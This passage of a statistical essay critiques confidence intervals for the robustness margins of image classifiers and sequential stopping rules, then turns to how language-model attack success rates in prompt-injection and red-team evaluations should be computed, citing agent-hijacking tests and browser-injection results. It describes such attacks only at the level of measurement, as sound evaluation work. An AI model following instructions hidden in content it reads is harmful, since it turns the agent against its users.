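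The printed rule also has an odd dip in coverage. At 71 images, the interval starts at the smallest value and has 96% coverage. At 72, it starts at the second-smallest, and coverage falls to 87% (own calculation). Kielhöfer and colleagues noticed jumps in their curves and correctly attributed them to the discrete binomial distribution. They suggest smoothing the curves with a normal approximation, but that would not restore the coverage.

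Mistakes with these positions are easy to make, even for people who write statistical software. *Better Confidence Intervals for Quantiles* simulated several packages and found that, for the 25% quantile of 11 observations, nominal 90% intervals from the "exact" method in an old version of EnvStats contained the true value only 76% of the time. The maintainer has since corrected the function and added the method the paper recommends, which interpolates between neighbouring values to bring the coverage close to the nominal level. In a simulation of the 80% quantile with 25 observations, the nominal 95% interval had a coverage of 95.0% with interpolation and 97.9% without. For the robustness margin, interpolation can narrow an interval that is slightly too wide, but it can't provide a lower end if the sample doesn't contain one.

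### An interval from the log-normal distribution

An assumption about the shape of the distribution makes it possible to estimate the margin from all the images instead of only the most fragile ones. If critical ε is log-normal, its logarithm follows a bell curve with some mean μ and standard deviation τ. The bell curve has 5% of its area more than 1.645 standard deviations below the mean, so the logarithm of the margin is

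ln m = μ − 1.645 τ

A sample gives estimates of μ and τ, namely the mean ȳ and the standard deviation s of the logarithms. To get an interval, consider how far ȳ is from the log margin, measured in standard errors:

T = (ȳ − ln m) / (s/√n)

If the target were the mean itself, T would follow the familiar t distribution, which allows for the error in s. Here the target is 1.645 τ lower, so T is centred near 1.645 √n instead of 0. The noncentral t distribution describes this case. It has two parameters, the degrees of freedom, n − 1, and the offset, 1.645 √n. Neither depends on μ or τ, so a computer can find the 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles of T without knowing them. Call these quantiles t₁ and t₂. In 95% of samples T is between them, and solving for ln m gives the interval

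ȳ − t₂ s/√n to ȳ − t₁ s/√n

The exponential function turns its two ends back into perturbation sizes.

Kielhöfer and colleagues use this interval, but they print the mean and standard deviation as averages over the critical ε values, although they explain that logarithms should be taken first. The printed formulas would give a margin of around 1, the full brightness range of a pixel, for any of these networks (own calculation), so the omission is almost certainly a typing error. Kielhöfer and colleagues also divide by n instead of n − 1 in the standard deviation, which makes s about 5% too small with ten images and 0.5% too small with 100.

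Suppose that 100 images have an average log critical ε of ln 0.04 and a spread of 0.6. The estimated margin is 0.04 × e^(−1.645 × 0.6), or 0.015. The interval runs from about 2.0 to 1.4 spreads below the mean on the log scale, which corresponds to ε values of 0.012 to 0.018. For a typical sample from the same distribution, the distribution-free interval with the correct positions would run from about 0.009 to 0.019 (own calculation).

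With ten images, the log-normal interval is about 2.3 spreads wide on the log scale, whereas the printed distribution-free interval is typically only 0.9 spreads wide (own calculation). This explains why, in the experiment, the distribution-free interval was narrower on average with fewer than 20 draws, and the log-normal one was narrower with more. When the log-normal assumption holds, an interval that doesn't require it should not be more precise. The distribution-free interval was narrow here because its lower end was in the wrong place.

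### How spread and gap determine the number of images

The advantage of the log-normal interval in larger samples follows from the standard errors of the two estimates. The log-normal estimate is ȳ − 1.645 s. The variance of ȳ is s²/n, and the variance of the sample standard deviation is about s²/(2n). For a bell curve the two errors are independent, so the standard error of the log margin is

s √((1 + 1.645²/2)/n) = 1.53 s/√n

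Without the log-normal formula, the estimate depends on the share of images below a given perturbation size. Near the margin this share is 5%, so its standard error is √(0.05 × 0.95/n), or 0.218/√n. To convert an error in the share into an error in the margin, we need to know how densely the images lie there. If the distribution really is log-normal, a small shift d on the log scale changes the share by 0.103 d/s, because 0.103 is the height of the standard bell curve at −1.645. Dividing the first number by the second gives a standard error of

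2.11 s/√n

The standard error of the average log critical ε is s/√n. By our own calculation, estimating the margin as precisely as this average therefore requires about 2.4 times as many images if we use the log-normal formula, and 4.5 times as many if we don't.

The distribution-free interval needs about 1.9 times as many images as the log-normal one, (2.11/1.53)², for any spread and any gap. Kielhöfer and colleagues found this difference when they compared 200 images with 100.

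The absolute numbers depend on the networks. Let g be the gap between the two log margins, which is the logarithm of their ratio, and suppose that both networks have the spread s. Each 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side, so two typical intervals just separate when the gap equals 3.92 standard errors. Solving for the number of images gives

n = (3.92 c s/g)²

where c is 2.11 for the distribution-free interval and 1.53 for the log-normal one. If the spreads differ, s is their average. The table lists the results for several cases (own calculation):

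| Spread s | Ratio of the two margins | Images per network, distribution-free | Images per network, log-normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.65 (g = 0.5) | 72 (the formula gives 25) | 13 |
| 0.6 | 1.65 (g = 0.5) | 99 | 52 |
| 1.2 | 1.65 (g = 0.5) | 395 | 208 |
| 0.6 | 1.28 (g = 0.25) | 395 | 208 |
| 0.6 | 1.11 (g = 0.1) | 2,470 | 1,300 |

Doubling the spread quadruples the number of images, and so does halving the gap. In the first row, the formula gives 25 images for the distribution-free interval, but it assumes a large sample and doesn't account for the minimum of 72. Detecting an 11% difference in the margin without assuming a log-normal distribution, as in the last row, would take between 10,000 and 27,000 hours of verification per network at the running times in the thesis.

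At these sample sizes the intervals typically just touch, so they would still overlap in about half of samples. For the intervals to separate in 95% of samples, the gap must be about 6.25 standard errors instead of 3.92, which takes 2.5 times as many images. If "reliably" means roughly that in the experiment, 100 images with the log-normal interval imply a gap of 0.96 spreads, and 200 images with the distribution-free interval imply 0.93 (own calculation). These figures should be close, because both methods were applied to the same pairs of networks.

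### Saving images with an interval for the difference

The strict overlap rule is also why the experiment produced so few wrong winners. Kielhöfer and colleagues describe their estimators as conservative, but most of the conservatism in the comparison comes from this rule.

An interval for the difference would have needed fewer images. For the log-normal method, it is the difference between the two estimated log margins, plus or minus 1.96 times its standard error. If the networks have equal spreads and separate samples, that standard error is √2 × 1.53 s/√n. Since both networks can be tested on the same images, a paired comparison reduces it further. If the correlation between their log critical ε values is ρ, the correlation between the two sample means is also ρ, but the correlation between the two sample standard deviations is only ρ². The standard error of the difference is then

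s √(2[(1 − ρ) + 1.35(1 − ρ²)]/n)

where 1.35 is 1.645²/2. Pairing thus helps less with the margin than with the average, where only the first term appears. An average pair of the 12 networks in the previous section had a rank correlation of 0.39 on test images. For such a pair, sharing the images saves 41% of them when comparing averages, 27% when comparing log-normal margins, and 15% when comparing distribution-free margins (own calculation). The last saving is small because an image that is among the most fragile 5% for one network often isn't for the other.

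The next table shows how many images per network give an 80% chance of detecting a log gap of 0.5 when the spread is 0.6 (own calculation):

| Method of comparison | Distribution-free | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Separate intervals must not overlap | 168 | 89 |
| Interval for the difference, separate images | 101 | 53 |
| Interval for the difference, shared images | 86 | 39 |

A paired comparison with the log-normal method needs about a quarter as many images as the overlap rule with the distribution-free interval. Most of this reduction does not require the log-normal assumption, since using an interval for the difference and testing the classifiers on the same images are enough to cut the number from 168 to 86.

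A researcher can use the bootstrap for the distribution-free version. A computer draws images with replacement from the sample, keeps each image's two critical ε values together, and calculates both margins and their difference. After many repetitions, the middle 95% of the differences form the interval. Such intervals tend to be a little too narrow. For single quantiles, *Better Confidence Intervals for Quantiles* found that nominal 95% bootstrap intervals covered the true value 92.0% of the time with 25 observations and 93.6% with 101. The bootstrap also can't find fragile images missing from the sample, so the warning about samples smaller than 72 applies here too.

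### What the experiment can't establish

The experiment has no independent ground truth. Kielhöfer and colleagues compare the small samples with the distribution-free interval at 850 draws, but both come from the same pool of about 1,000 images. Because images are drawn with replacement, the 850 draws contain fewer than 600 different images. The 1,000 repetitions are a good measure of how quickly a sample reproduces the pool's ranking, but they don't test whether that ranking is right. With a spread of 0.6 and 1,000 images per network, the ratio of two margins is uncertain by about 12% in either direction if we treat the samples as separate (own calculation). That is small compared with the gaps found in the experiment, so the two winners in the pool are probably also winners on new images of the same kind.

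The tie between `net` and `relu_4_1024` is less certain, because it means only that their intervals still overlapped at 850 draws, which is typical for any gap below about 19% at a spread of 0.6 (own calculation). The grid adds to the uncertainty. In the per-class study by Bosman, Münz and colleagues, 94.8% of `net`'s correctly classified images and 93.9% of `relu_4_1024`'s were robust at ε = 0.012, so both margins are probably just below 0.012. One grid step of 0.002 is about a sixth of such a margin, so two networks whose margins differ by 10% could easily get the same recorded value.

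These percentages also explain why the two networks appear equal. In the same study, `relu_4_1024` was much more robust at ε = 0.04, but the two robustness curves come close together near the 95% level. With a different tolerated failure rate, one network could therefore appear clearly more robust. Kielhöfer and colleagues point out that their results hold only for the 5% rate.

They also tested whether the log-normal interval is accurate, but their test would miss fairly large errors. For each sample size, they checked whether the ground truth overlapped with the range from the 2.5% quantile of the 1,000 lower ends to the 97.5% quantile of the 1,000 upper ends. This range is about twice as wide as a typical single interval. With a spread of 0.6, the log-normal estimate could be around 55% too high at 100 draws, or 23% too high at 850, and still pass (own calculation). A better test would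 measure coverage by counting how many of the 1,000 intervals contain the margin of the whole pool.

Such a test matters because a poor log-normal fit creates a bias that doesn't shrink with more images. In the previous section, the log-normal curve for `relu_4_1024` predicted too few fragile images and gave a margin of 0.016, whereas the observed margin was just below 0.012. If the bias were that large, the typical log-normal interval would be entirely above 0.012 from about 60 images on (own calculation). The real bias is probably smaller, because the experiment calculates the mean and spread directly from the logarithms, and the additional fragile images increase that spread and so lower the estimated margin. The distribution-free interval doesn't have this problem, so it is the safer choice when there is enough compute for a few hundred images.

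The fit is likely to be worse for adversarially trained networks, as Bosman and colleagues found, and researchers interested in robustness would most want to compare those networks. All three networks in the experiment had ordinary training. They form only three pairs, and `net_256x4` loses in both pairs that have a winner, so the figures of 100 and 200 images come from two similar comparisons. Kielhöfer and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment needs repeating on more networks. Until then, the formula, with an estimated spread and the smallest gap that matters, is a better guide to the number of images needed than either figure.

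The choice between the two intervals is harder at lower tolerated failure rates, which Kielhöfer and colleagues expect for some tasks. At a rate of 1%, the distribution-free interval needs about 3.8 times as many images as the log-normal one, instead of 1.9 times (own calculation). But the log-normal estimate then depends on the shape of the distribution further out in the tail, where a pool of 1,000 images provides only about ten values for checking the fit.

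## An earlier analysis that ranked the same three classifiers differently

The experiment on the robustness margin grew out of Kielhöfer's thesis, which used the same three digit classifiers and almost the same images. The thesis ranks `net_256x4` as the most robust of the three, but the later paper ranks it as the least robust. Both rankings use about 1,000 images per network, so sampling error probably doesn't explain the disagreement. The thesis also tried to estimate the margin from about 30 images, and the paper recommends adding images until two intervals no longer overlap. Both methods save computation, but they can make one network appear more robust than another when it isn't.

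### One network above two, or two above one

Kielhöfer computed distribution-free 95% intervals for the margin that 95% of correctly classified images reach. The table sets them beside the ranking in the paper:

| Network | Interval in the thesis | Rank in the thesis | Rank in the paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| `net_256x4` | 0.017 to 0.025 | Most robust | Least robust |
| `net` | 0.009 to 0.017 | Below `net_256x4` | Tied for most robust |
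| `relu_4_1024` | 0.007 to 0.015 | Below `net_256x4` | Tied for most robust |

The thesis describes the interval for `net_256x4` as strictly above the other two, although it touches the one for `net` at 0.017. They touch only because Kielhöfer extended each interval by one step of 0.002 to allow for the grid of perturbation sizes. Without this extension, the values that the verifier proved safe run from 0.017 to 0.023 for `net_256x4` and from 0.009 to 0.015 for `net`, which leaves a small gap (own calculation).

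Kielhöfer and colleagues do not cite the thesis or give a reason for the new order. The two works differ in their choice of images, which the thesis describes as the first 1,000 test images and the paper as the first 100 of each digit. But the digits in MNIST are roughly equally common, so the two sets should share more than 90% of their images. In the thesis, fewer than 40 of the 1,000 images can have a critical ε below 0.017 for `net_256x4`. For this network to rank below `net`, more than 60 would need a critical ε below about 0.009, if `net`'s interval did not change (own calculation). Replacing fewer than 100 images is very unlikely to have that effect.

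Mixed-up network names can't be the whole explanation either, because swapping names can't change how many networks share first place. In the thesis, one network is ahead of two that are tied, while in the paper, two tied networks are ahead of one.

Reversing the comparison would produce exactly the paper's ranking, because it swaps the winner and loser in each pair and leaves ties unchanged. This could happen in a line of code or in a figure's legend. The number of images in the experiment also fits this explanation. Based on the midpoints of the thesis's intervals, the margin of `net_256x4` is about 1.6 times that of `net` and 1.9 times that of `relu_4_1024`. With a spread of 0.6, the formula from the previous section then gives about 270 and 150 images as the numbers needed for distribution-free intervals to separate in 95% of samples (own calculation). The paper reports that at least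 200 were necessary. The gaps in the two works therefore seem to be about the same size but in opposite directions.

This evidence is circumstantial, and a different set of critical ε values could also have changed the order. The average critical ε doesn't help to decide between the rankings, because it is almost the same for `net_256x4` and `relu_4_1024`, but the margin of `relu_4_1024` is close to that of `net`. Anyone with the original values could settle the question in minutes by sorting them and looking at the most fragile 5% for each network. If the comparison was reversed, the paper's estimates of 100 and 200 images would remain valid, since they depend on how often small samples agree with the full pool and not on which network ranks higher.

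### A Bayesian estimate from about 30 images

Kielhöfer's thesis proposes an estimator meant to avoid measuring 1,000 images per network. It assumes that robustness follows a log-normal distribution and uses Bayes's rule to update the probability of each candidate value as data come in.

The program divides the range of perturbation sizes from 0 to 0.4 into about 200 bins and asks how probable it is that the margin lies in each. A log-normal curve has two parameters. Once a candidate margin ε is fixed, exactly 5% of the curve must lie below it, which leaves one parameter free, the median. The program draws 1,000 medians at random between ε and 0.4. For each resulting curve, it calculates the probability of the data as

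∏ [F(Uᵢ) − F(Lᵢ)]

where F(x) is the share of the curve below x, and Lᵢ and Uᵢ are the largest perturbation size proved safe for image i and the next size on the grid. The average over the 1,000 medians measures how well the candidate fits. The program does this for ten candidates per bin, scales the results so that they add up to 1, and takes the middle 95% as the interval.

The procedure then adds another image, drops the bins whose probability has reached zero, and divides the remaining range into finer bins. It stops when this range is at most 0.004 wide, or when an image brings the probability of every bin to zero. In the second case, it discards that image. Kielhöfer reports that the run usually ends the second way, after about 30 images, and attributes this to the restrictive log-normal assumption.

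A simpler reason may be rounding. A log-normal curve gives every range of perturbation sizes some positive probability, so no data can bring the exact result to zero, but a computer rounds very small numbers to zero. Each image multiplies the result by roughly 0.01 to 0.04, so after 23 to 33 images it falls below 10⁻⁴⁵, about the smallest number that the common 32-bit format can represent. In the 64-bit format, rounding to zero would take more than 150 images (own calculation). If the program used 32-bit numbers, rounding made it stop and would also have removed bins that were still plausible, which would explain why some intervals were only 0.0001 wide.

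If Kielhöfer's explanation is right, the last step creates a different problem by discarding an image that the log-normal curve fits badly. That image may be one of the unusually fragile ones that determine the margin.

Kielhöfer ran the estimator 100 times on each network with different images and counted how often its interval overlapped the distribution-free one from all the images:

| Network | Runs that overlap the reference | Average interval | Lowest interval | Highest interval |
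|---|---|---|---|---|
| `net` | 95 of 100 | 0.010 to 0.017 | 0.002 to 0.008 | 0.015 to 0.025 |
| `net_256x4` | 81 of 100 | 0.017 to 0.031 | 0.004 to 0.010 | 0.026 to 0.047 |
| `relu_4_1024` | 86 of 100 | 0.010 to 0.022 | 0.001 to 0.008 | 0.021 to 0.037 |

According to the thesis, the interval from an adequate model should overlap the reference every time. This is slightly too strict, since a valid 95% interval based on 30 images would overlap in about 98 of 100 runs (own calculation). The result for `net` is not far below this. The other two are clearly too low, even though overlap is a lenient test, because an interval can touch the edge of the reference without containing the true margin.

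### How a wrong model names a wrong winner

Suppose the thesis's reference intervals are right and `net_256x4` has the largest margin. A researcher would still conclude that `net` is more robust if their 30 images happened to give the lowest interval for `net_256x4`, 0.004 to 0.010, and they got the highest interval for `net`, 0.015 to 0.025. These intervals don't overlap, so the researcher would see no sign of the mistake.

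That pair is rare, since each interval is the most extreme of 100. But an extreme result for `net_256x4` and an ordinary one for `net` can also produce the wrong winner, because the lowest interval for `net_256x4` ends at 0.0100 and the average interval for `net` starts at 0.0102. The thesis doesn't list all the intervals, so the total rate of wrong winners is unknown. Using the same 30 images for both networks would probably lower that rate, because a very fragile image in the sample would tend to pull both estimates down.

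Some of these errors come from the small samples and would become rarer with more images, but the bias from a poor log-normal fit, discussed in the previous section, would remain. If the real distribution has more fragile images than the curve predicts, the estimated margin is too high.

The averages in the table suggest that the bias differs between networks, so it doesn't cancel out in a comparison. The middle of the average Bayesian interval is above the middle of the reference interval by 6% for `net`, 14% for `net_256x4` and 43% for `relu_4_1024` (own calculation). The reference intervals are centred on 0.013 for `net` and 0.011 for `relu_4_1024`, but the average Bayesian intervals are centred on 0.014 and 0.016. The distribution-free intervals overlap too much to establish an order between these two networks. But if `net` does have the slightly larger margin, the log-normal model would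 eventually give the opposite order, and its intervals would look more and more convincing as the sample grew.

The upward bias explains only a small part of the missed overlaps. At the average widths in the table, valid intervals with the same bias would still overlap in about 98 or 99 of 100 runs (own calculation). So the estimates must vary more from run to run than a log-normal distribution implies, which a few extremely fragile images could cause, or some of the intervals must be too narrow, which rounding could cause.

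Kielhöfer reasonably concludes that the log-normal assumption is an improvement but too strict for the estimator to be reliable. The thesis suggests a mixture of several distributions as a more flexible model. It also suggests a standard interval on the logarithms, which the later paper adopted. The interval avoids the problems with bins and rounding but still relies on the log-normal shape.

### The computing time that small samples save

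Using 30 images is attractive because it takes much less time. The Bayesian estimator took an average of 30 hours for `net`, 62 for `net_256x4` and 58 for `relu_4_1024`. The thesis lists between 4,049 and 10,792 hours for the full sets and describes the estimator as typically around 100 times faster.

These two sets of times are inconsistent. Measuring 30 images instead of 1,000 should cut the time by a factor of about 33, but the listed times differ by factors of 134 to 187. The average time per image should be about the same, because the 30 images came from the full sets, but it was about one to two hours for the Bayesian runs and 4 to 11 hours for the full sets (own calculation). The two totals in the thesis must have been counted in different ways, or the Bayesian runs used far fewer than 30 images. The shorter times per image are closer to the average of just under two hours that Bosman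 and colleagues report for the 12 networks.

Testing 30 images instead of 1,000 reduces computing time by a factor of 33. At two hours per image, 1,000 images take 12 weeks on one machine, while 30 take two and a half days. A researcher who wants to compare a dozen networks will therefore look for a way to use fewer images.

### Nine networks and 36 undecided pairs

The thesis also lists results for the other nine of the 12 networks, for which only about 100 test images were available:

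| Network | Distribution-free interval, about 100 images | Average Bayesian interval |
|---|---|---|
| `nn` | 0.001 to 0.011 | 0.004 to 0.008 |
| `net_256x2` | 0.007 to 0.021 | 0.013 to 0.018 |
| `relu_9_100` | 0.009 to 0.027 | 0.012 to 0.022 |
| `relu_3_100` | 0.005 to 0.031 | 0.014 to 0.025 |
| `relu_3_50` | 0.007 to 0.027 | 0.017 to 0.026 |
| `relu_6_100` | 0.009 to 0.027 | 0.017 to 0.029 |
| `relu_9_200` | 0.009 to 0.033 | 0.017 to 0.030 |
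| `relu_6_200` | 0.005 to 0.033 | 0.018 to 0.031 |
| `net_256x6` | 0.005 to 0.033 | 0.018 to 0.030 |

Every distribution-free interval contains the range from 0.009 to 0.011, so the overlap rule separates none of the 36 pairs among the nine networks. According to the thesis, these measurements took about 9,800 hours in total (own calculation).

These results do not show that the nine networks are equally robust. The intervals for `nn` and `relu_9_200` overlap only from 0.009 to 0.011, and most of the interval for `relu_9_200` lies far above that range. Taking the midpoint of each interval as the estimate gives a rough 95% interval for the difference of 0.002 to 0.028. The same method also places `relu_6_100` and `relu_9_100` above `nn` (own calculation). Three differences among 36 comparisons are not strong evidence, but `nn` is the less robust network in all three, and Bosman and colleagues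 had already found it to be the least robust of the 12.

More differences appear under the log-normal assumption, where the average Bayesian interval for `nn` lies below those of all eight other networks, even though it uses only about 30 images. `nn` probably does rank last, because it is so much weaker than the others that a moderate bias wouldn't change its place. The intervals for the other eight overlap with one another under both methods. Kielhöfer draws no conclusions from these nine networks because 100 images are too few for a reliable reference, and the wide intervals support that decision.

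### Adding images until the intervals separate

A researcher in this position would naturally measure more images. Kielhöfer and colleagues recommend collecting critical ε values, recomputing the two intervals as the sample grows, and stopping when they no longer overlap. This ends clear comparisons early and leaves the computation for close ones. They argue that the classifier chosen this way is very likely the more robust one, since the intervals in their experiment rarely separated in the wrong direction.

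That experiment drew new sets of images for each sample size and counted the wrong winners at that size alone. But someone who follows the advice checks the same sample repeatedly as it grows, and a false separation at any check ends the comparison, so the relevant number is the probability of at least one false separation across all the checks.

This is higher because each extra look is another opportunity to mistake chance for a real difference. The estimated difference between two equally robust networks drifts above and below zero as the sample grows, sometimes by an unusually large amount. With a fixed sample size, a large difference matters only if it is present at the end, whereas a researcher who looks repeatedly stops when it appears and reports a winner, although the next 100 images might have removed it.

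The table gives the probability of a false winner between two equally robust networks when a researcher looks at equal intervals, for example after every 100 images. It assumes separate images, equal standard errors and approximately normal estimates (own calculation):

| Number of looks | 95% interval for the difference excludes zero | Two separate 95% intervals do not overlap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.6% |
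| 2 | 8% | 1.0% |
| 5 | 14% | 1.9% |
| 10 | 19% | 2.8% |
| 20 | 25% | 3.8% |
| 100 | 37% | about 6% |

Repeated looks at the data quickly make the ordinary interval for the difference unreliable. The overlap rule is stricter, so its error rate starts much lower and, though it also rises, stays below 5% for up to roughly 40 looks. A researcher who compares two networks with this rule after every 100 images, up to 1,000, has a false-winner rate of about 3%, so the paper's advice is reasonable for this use.

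This protection requires intervals that have their stated coverage at every check, but the paper's printed rule for distribution-free intervals doesn't provide that coverage in small samples. With that rule, someone who checks the results after 10, 20, 50 and 100 images would name a false winner in at least 21% of cases and possibly as many as 34% (own calculation). Starting the checks at 100 images avoids most of these errors.

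The standard errors also have to be similar. If one is five times the other, the false-winner rate after ten looks is about 9% instead of 3% (own calculation). With more than two networks, as on a leaderboard, each additional pair is another opportunity for error. The strict rule also doesn't protect against a wrong model, since a biased interval eventually separates from the other one if the researcher keeps adding images. Sharing images between the networks makes false separations rarer, but this effect is small for the margin.

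Even when stopping at the first separation picks the right winner, an early stop exaggerates the gap, because intervals from a small sample separate only if the observed gap is large. With a spread of 0.6 and log-normal intervals, two networks typically separate at 50 images only if their estimated margins differ by a factor of at least 1.66 (own calculation). If the true factor is 1.2, every comparison that stops at 50 images in favour of the better network overstates its lead. A researcher who needs the size of the difference should measure it on a new set of images after stopping.

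### Intervals that remain valid at every look

One remedy is to plan the number of looks in advance and use a stricter threshold at each. For ten equally spaced looks, the difference must exceed 2.56 standard errors instead of 1.96 to keep the total error at 5%. This is still less strict than the overlap rule, which requires 2.77.

A confidence sequence doesn't require such a plan. It is a series of intervals, one for each sample size, that all contain the true value at the same time with a probability of at least 95%. For an ordinary 95% interval, this guarantee holds only at a single sample size chosen beforehand. With a confidence sequence, the researcher can check the results after every image and stop for any reason, and the error rate still holds. In *Sequential estimation of quantiles with applications to A/B testing and best-arm identification*, Howard and Ramdas (2022) construct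 confidence sequences for quantiles without assuming any shape for the distribution, so their methods apply directly to the robustness margin.

A simple sequence of this kind can be built from the binomial distribution. As in the previous section, let K be the number of images, out of n, with a critical ε below a candidate margin m. If m is the true margin, K has the binomial probability P(K), with a 5% chance for each image. Now compare this with a vaguer hypothesis, under which the chance could be anything from 0 to 100% with equal probability. Every count from 0 to n is then equally likely and has probability 1/(n + 1). The ratio of the two probabilities is

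1 / [(n + 1) P(K)]

If m is the true margin, this ratio behaves like a gambler's capital in a fair game. It starts at 1, and its expected value after the next image equals its current value. By Ville's inequality, a gambler who can't go into debt has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever multiplying the starting capital by 20. So if we reject m as soon as the ratio reaches 20, we have at most a 5% chance of ever rejecting the true margin.

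The candidates that remain form an interval between two positions in the sorted sample, just as in the ordinary method (own calculation):

| Images | Ordinary 95% interval, one look | Confidence sequence, any number of looks |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1st to 11th value | 0 to 14th value |
| 200 | 4th to 17th value | 1st to 23rd value |
| 500 | 16th to 36th value | 9th to 45th value |
| 1,000 | 37th to 65th value | 26th to 78th value |

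The lower end of the sequence stays at 0 until the sample has 158 images, compared with 72 for the ordinary interval. At 1,000 images, the sequence spans nearly twice as many positions as the interval.

To compare two networks, a researcher can compute a 97.5% confidence sequence for each and stop when the sequences no longer overlap. If the networks' margins are equal, this can happen only if at least one sequence misses its true value, which has a probability of at most 2 × 2.5% = 5%. This bound also holds when both networks are tested on the same images. The images must come in random order, so it isn't safe to test all the images of one digit before moving on to the next.

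With a spread of 0.6 and margins that differ by a factor of 1.65, these sequences need about 450 images to separate, while ordinary distribution-free intervals typically need 99 (own calculation). Sequences tuned to the low quantile and the expected sample size would need fewer. Howard and Ramdas also give a version that covers all quantiles at once. It is even wider, but it lets a researcher choose the tolerated failure rate after seeing the results.

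Checking the result after every image requires much less extra data when the comparison is of robust accuracy at one perturbation size chosen in advance and both networks are tested on the same images. As in McNemar's test, only the images on which the networks disagree matter, and the same formula applies with a probability of one half instead of 5%. If all disagreements favour one network, the ordinary exact test becomes significant after six of them, and the sequential test stops after eight, only two more (own calculation).

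When two networks are equally robust, a stopping rule of this kind never ends the comparison, except in the few cases where it declares a false winner. Kielhöfer and colleagues don't set a limit on the number of images, so the search for a winner could use up the whole test set, at several hours per image. A researcher can avoid this by setting one, or by also stopping when a confidence sequence for the difference lies entirely within a margin of equivalence.

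## Language models compared on few prompts and many attempts

A language model picks its words partly at random, so the same attack can fail once and succeed on the next attempt, whereas an image classifier normally gives the same answer every time it is given the same image. Researchers therefore measure a language model's robustness by repeating each prompt and reporting the attack success rate, the share of attempts that made the model do something it should not have done. Thousands of results may come from only a few dozen prompts, and a confidence interval calculated as if those results were independent is far too narrow.

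### Variance between prompts and within prompts

Each prompt has its own success probability. An attack may work almost every time on one prompt and never on another. With K attempts on each of n prompts, Miller's formula for the variance of an average score becomes

B/n + W/(nK)

where B is the variance between prompts and W is the average variance of single attempts on the same prompt. More attempts shrink only the W term.

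Suppose that there are 100 prompts, with an average success probability of 30% and a standard deviation between prompts of 0.3. Then B is 0.09. A single attempt on a random prompt has a total variance of 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, which leaves 0.12 for W (own calculation):

| Design | Standard error |
|---|---|
| 100 prompts, 1 attempt each | 4.6 points |
| 100 prompts, 10 attempts each | 3.2 points |
| 100 prompts, unlimited attempts | 3.0 points |
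| 1,000 prompts, 1 attempt each | 1.4 points |

Applying the usual formula to the 1,000 attempts from the second design as if they were independent also gives 1.4 points, but the resulting "95%" interval contains the true rate only about 63% of the time. If two equally robust models are each tested this way on separate prompts, the comparison shows a false difference in about 37% of cases (own calculation).

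This kind of error seems to be common. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Messing found that the standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines are 40 to 60% too small. The incorrect standard error in the example is 55% too small. *evalci* (2026), which presents a Python library for comparing language models, states that allowing for repeated attempts can more than triple the standard error. It cites Miller for this, but Miller's factor of three comes from reading-comprehension questions that share a passage, not from repeated attempts. The same correction works for both kinds of dependence.

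With a fixed number of attempts, using a new prompt for each one is best. But a realistic prompt can take a long time to write. If writing a prompt takes c times as long as making an attempt, the most efficient number of attempts per prompt is √(cW/B). In the example, ten or twelve attempts per prompt are about right if writing a prompt takes as long as making 100 attempts (own calculation).

Making the model less random is a poor alternative. At a temperature of zero, a model always chooses the most likely next word, so W disappears, but Miller shows that B can grow. In his example of true-or-false questions, B triples, so the total variance of a single attempt stays the same, and repeated attempts can no longer reduce it.

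### Resampling whole prompts

The simplest correction is to average the attempts on each prompt and calculate the standard error from those averages. Suppose five prompts had 0, 0, 1, 4 and 10 successes in ten attempts each. The success rate is 30%, and the standard error from the five averages is 19 points. Treating the 50 attempts as independent gives a standard error of 6.5 points (own calculation).

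The bootstrap also works for more complicated scores, provided that it resamples whole prompts, each with all ten of its attempts. One resample might include the second prompt once and the third and fifth twice each, which gives 22 successes in 50 attempts, or 44%. In a paired comparison, each resampled prompt includes both models' attempts. Five prompts are far too few for a reliable interval. The warning by Bowyer and colleagues about tests with fewer than a few hundred items applies to the number of prompts, however many attempts each one gets.

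Prompts can also depend on one another. *A Calibrated Instrument* asks each question in several paraphrases, so it resamples whole questions instead of single paraphrases. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested how easily attackers could hijack agents when it assessed the model GLM-5.2. It combined four malicious tasks with three routes of attack, such as email. For each model and combination, it used separate development data to select the best of 31 public attacks, which avoids the bias of choosing an attack by its test score. But scenarios with the same task and route share one attack, so there may be only 12 largely independent groups, however many scenarios each contains.

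In public competitions, attempts are also clustered by participant. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a competition in which 464 participants made over 271,000 attempts, an average of almost 600 each. In an earlier competition with the UK AI Security Institute, the security firm Gray Swan ranked models by attack success rate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came first with thinking on, at 1.47% of 110,089 chats, and second with thinking off, at 1.61% of 118,905. This gap would be significant if all chats were independent (z = 2.9), but not if dependence between chats multiplied the variance by more than 2.15 (own calculation). In the example with 100 prompts, the multiplier was almost 5.

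### Four models in 129 browser scenarios

Anthropic compared four of its Claude models in the system card for Claude Opus 5, published in July 2026. One part measures how well agents that use a web browser resist prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in content that an agent reads during a task. The test has 129 scenarios, each treated as one instance, with ten attempts per scenario. A program checks whether the injection succeeded.

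The table shows the results with thinking switched on and without additional safeguards. The percentages refer to all attempts (the standard errors, in percentage points, are own calculations):

| Model | Successful attempts | Scenarios with a success | Standard error, attempts independent | Standard error, by scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 | 0.93% | 9 of 129 | 0.3 | 0.3 to 0.4 |
| Opus 5 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 0.5 | 1.1 to 1.5 |
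| Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 71 of 129 | 1.3 | 2.4 to 3.8 |
| Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 81 of 129 | 1.3 | 2.1 to 3.8 |

Anthropic does not list a success rate for each scenario, so the last column gives a range. For Opus 5, about 48 successes occurred in 11 scenarios. The standard error is lowest if each of these scenarios had four or five successes, and highest if four had ten each and the other seven had one or two.

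The sample clearly separates four of the six pairs of models. Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 are each more robust than both Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8, with a z-score of at least 6 however the successes were distributed. The sample doesn't show whether Mythos 5 or Opus 4.8 is more robust, unless the correlation between their per-scenario results is above 0.9.

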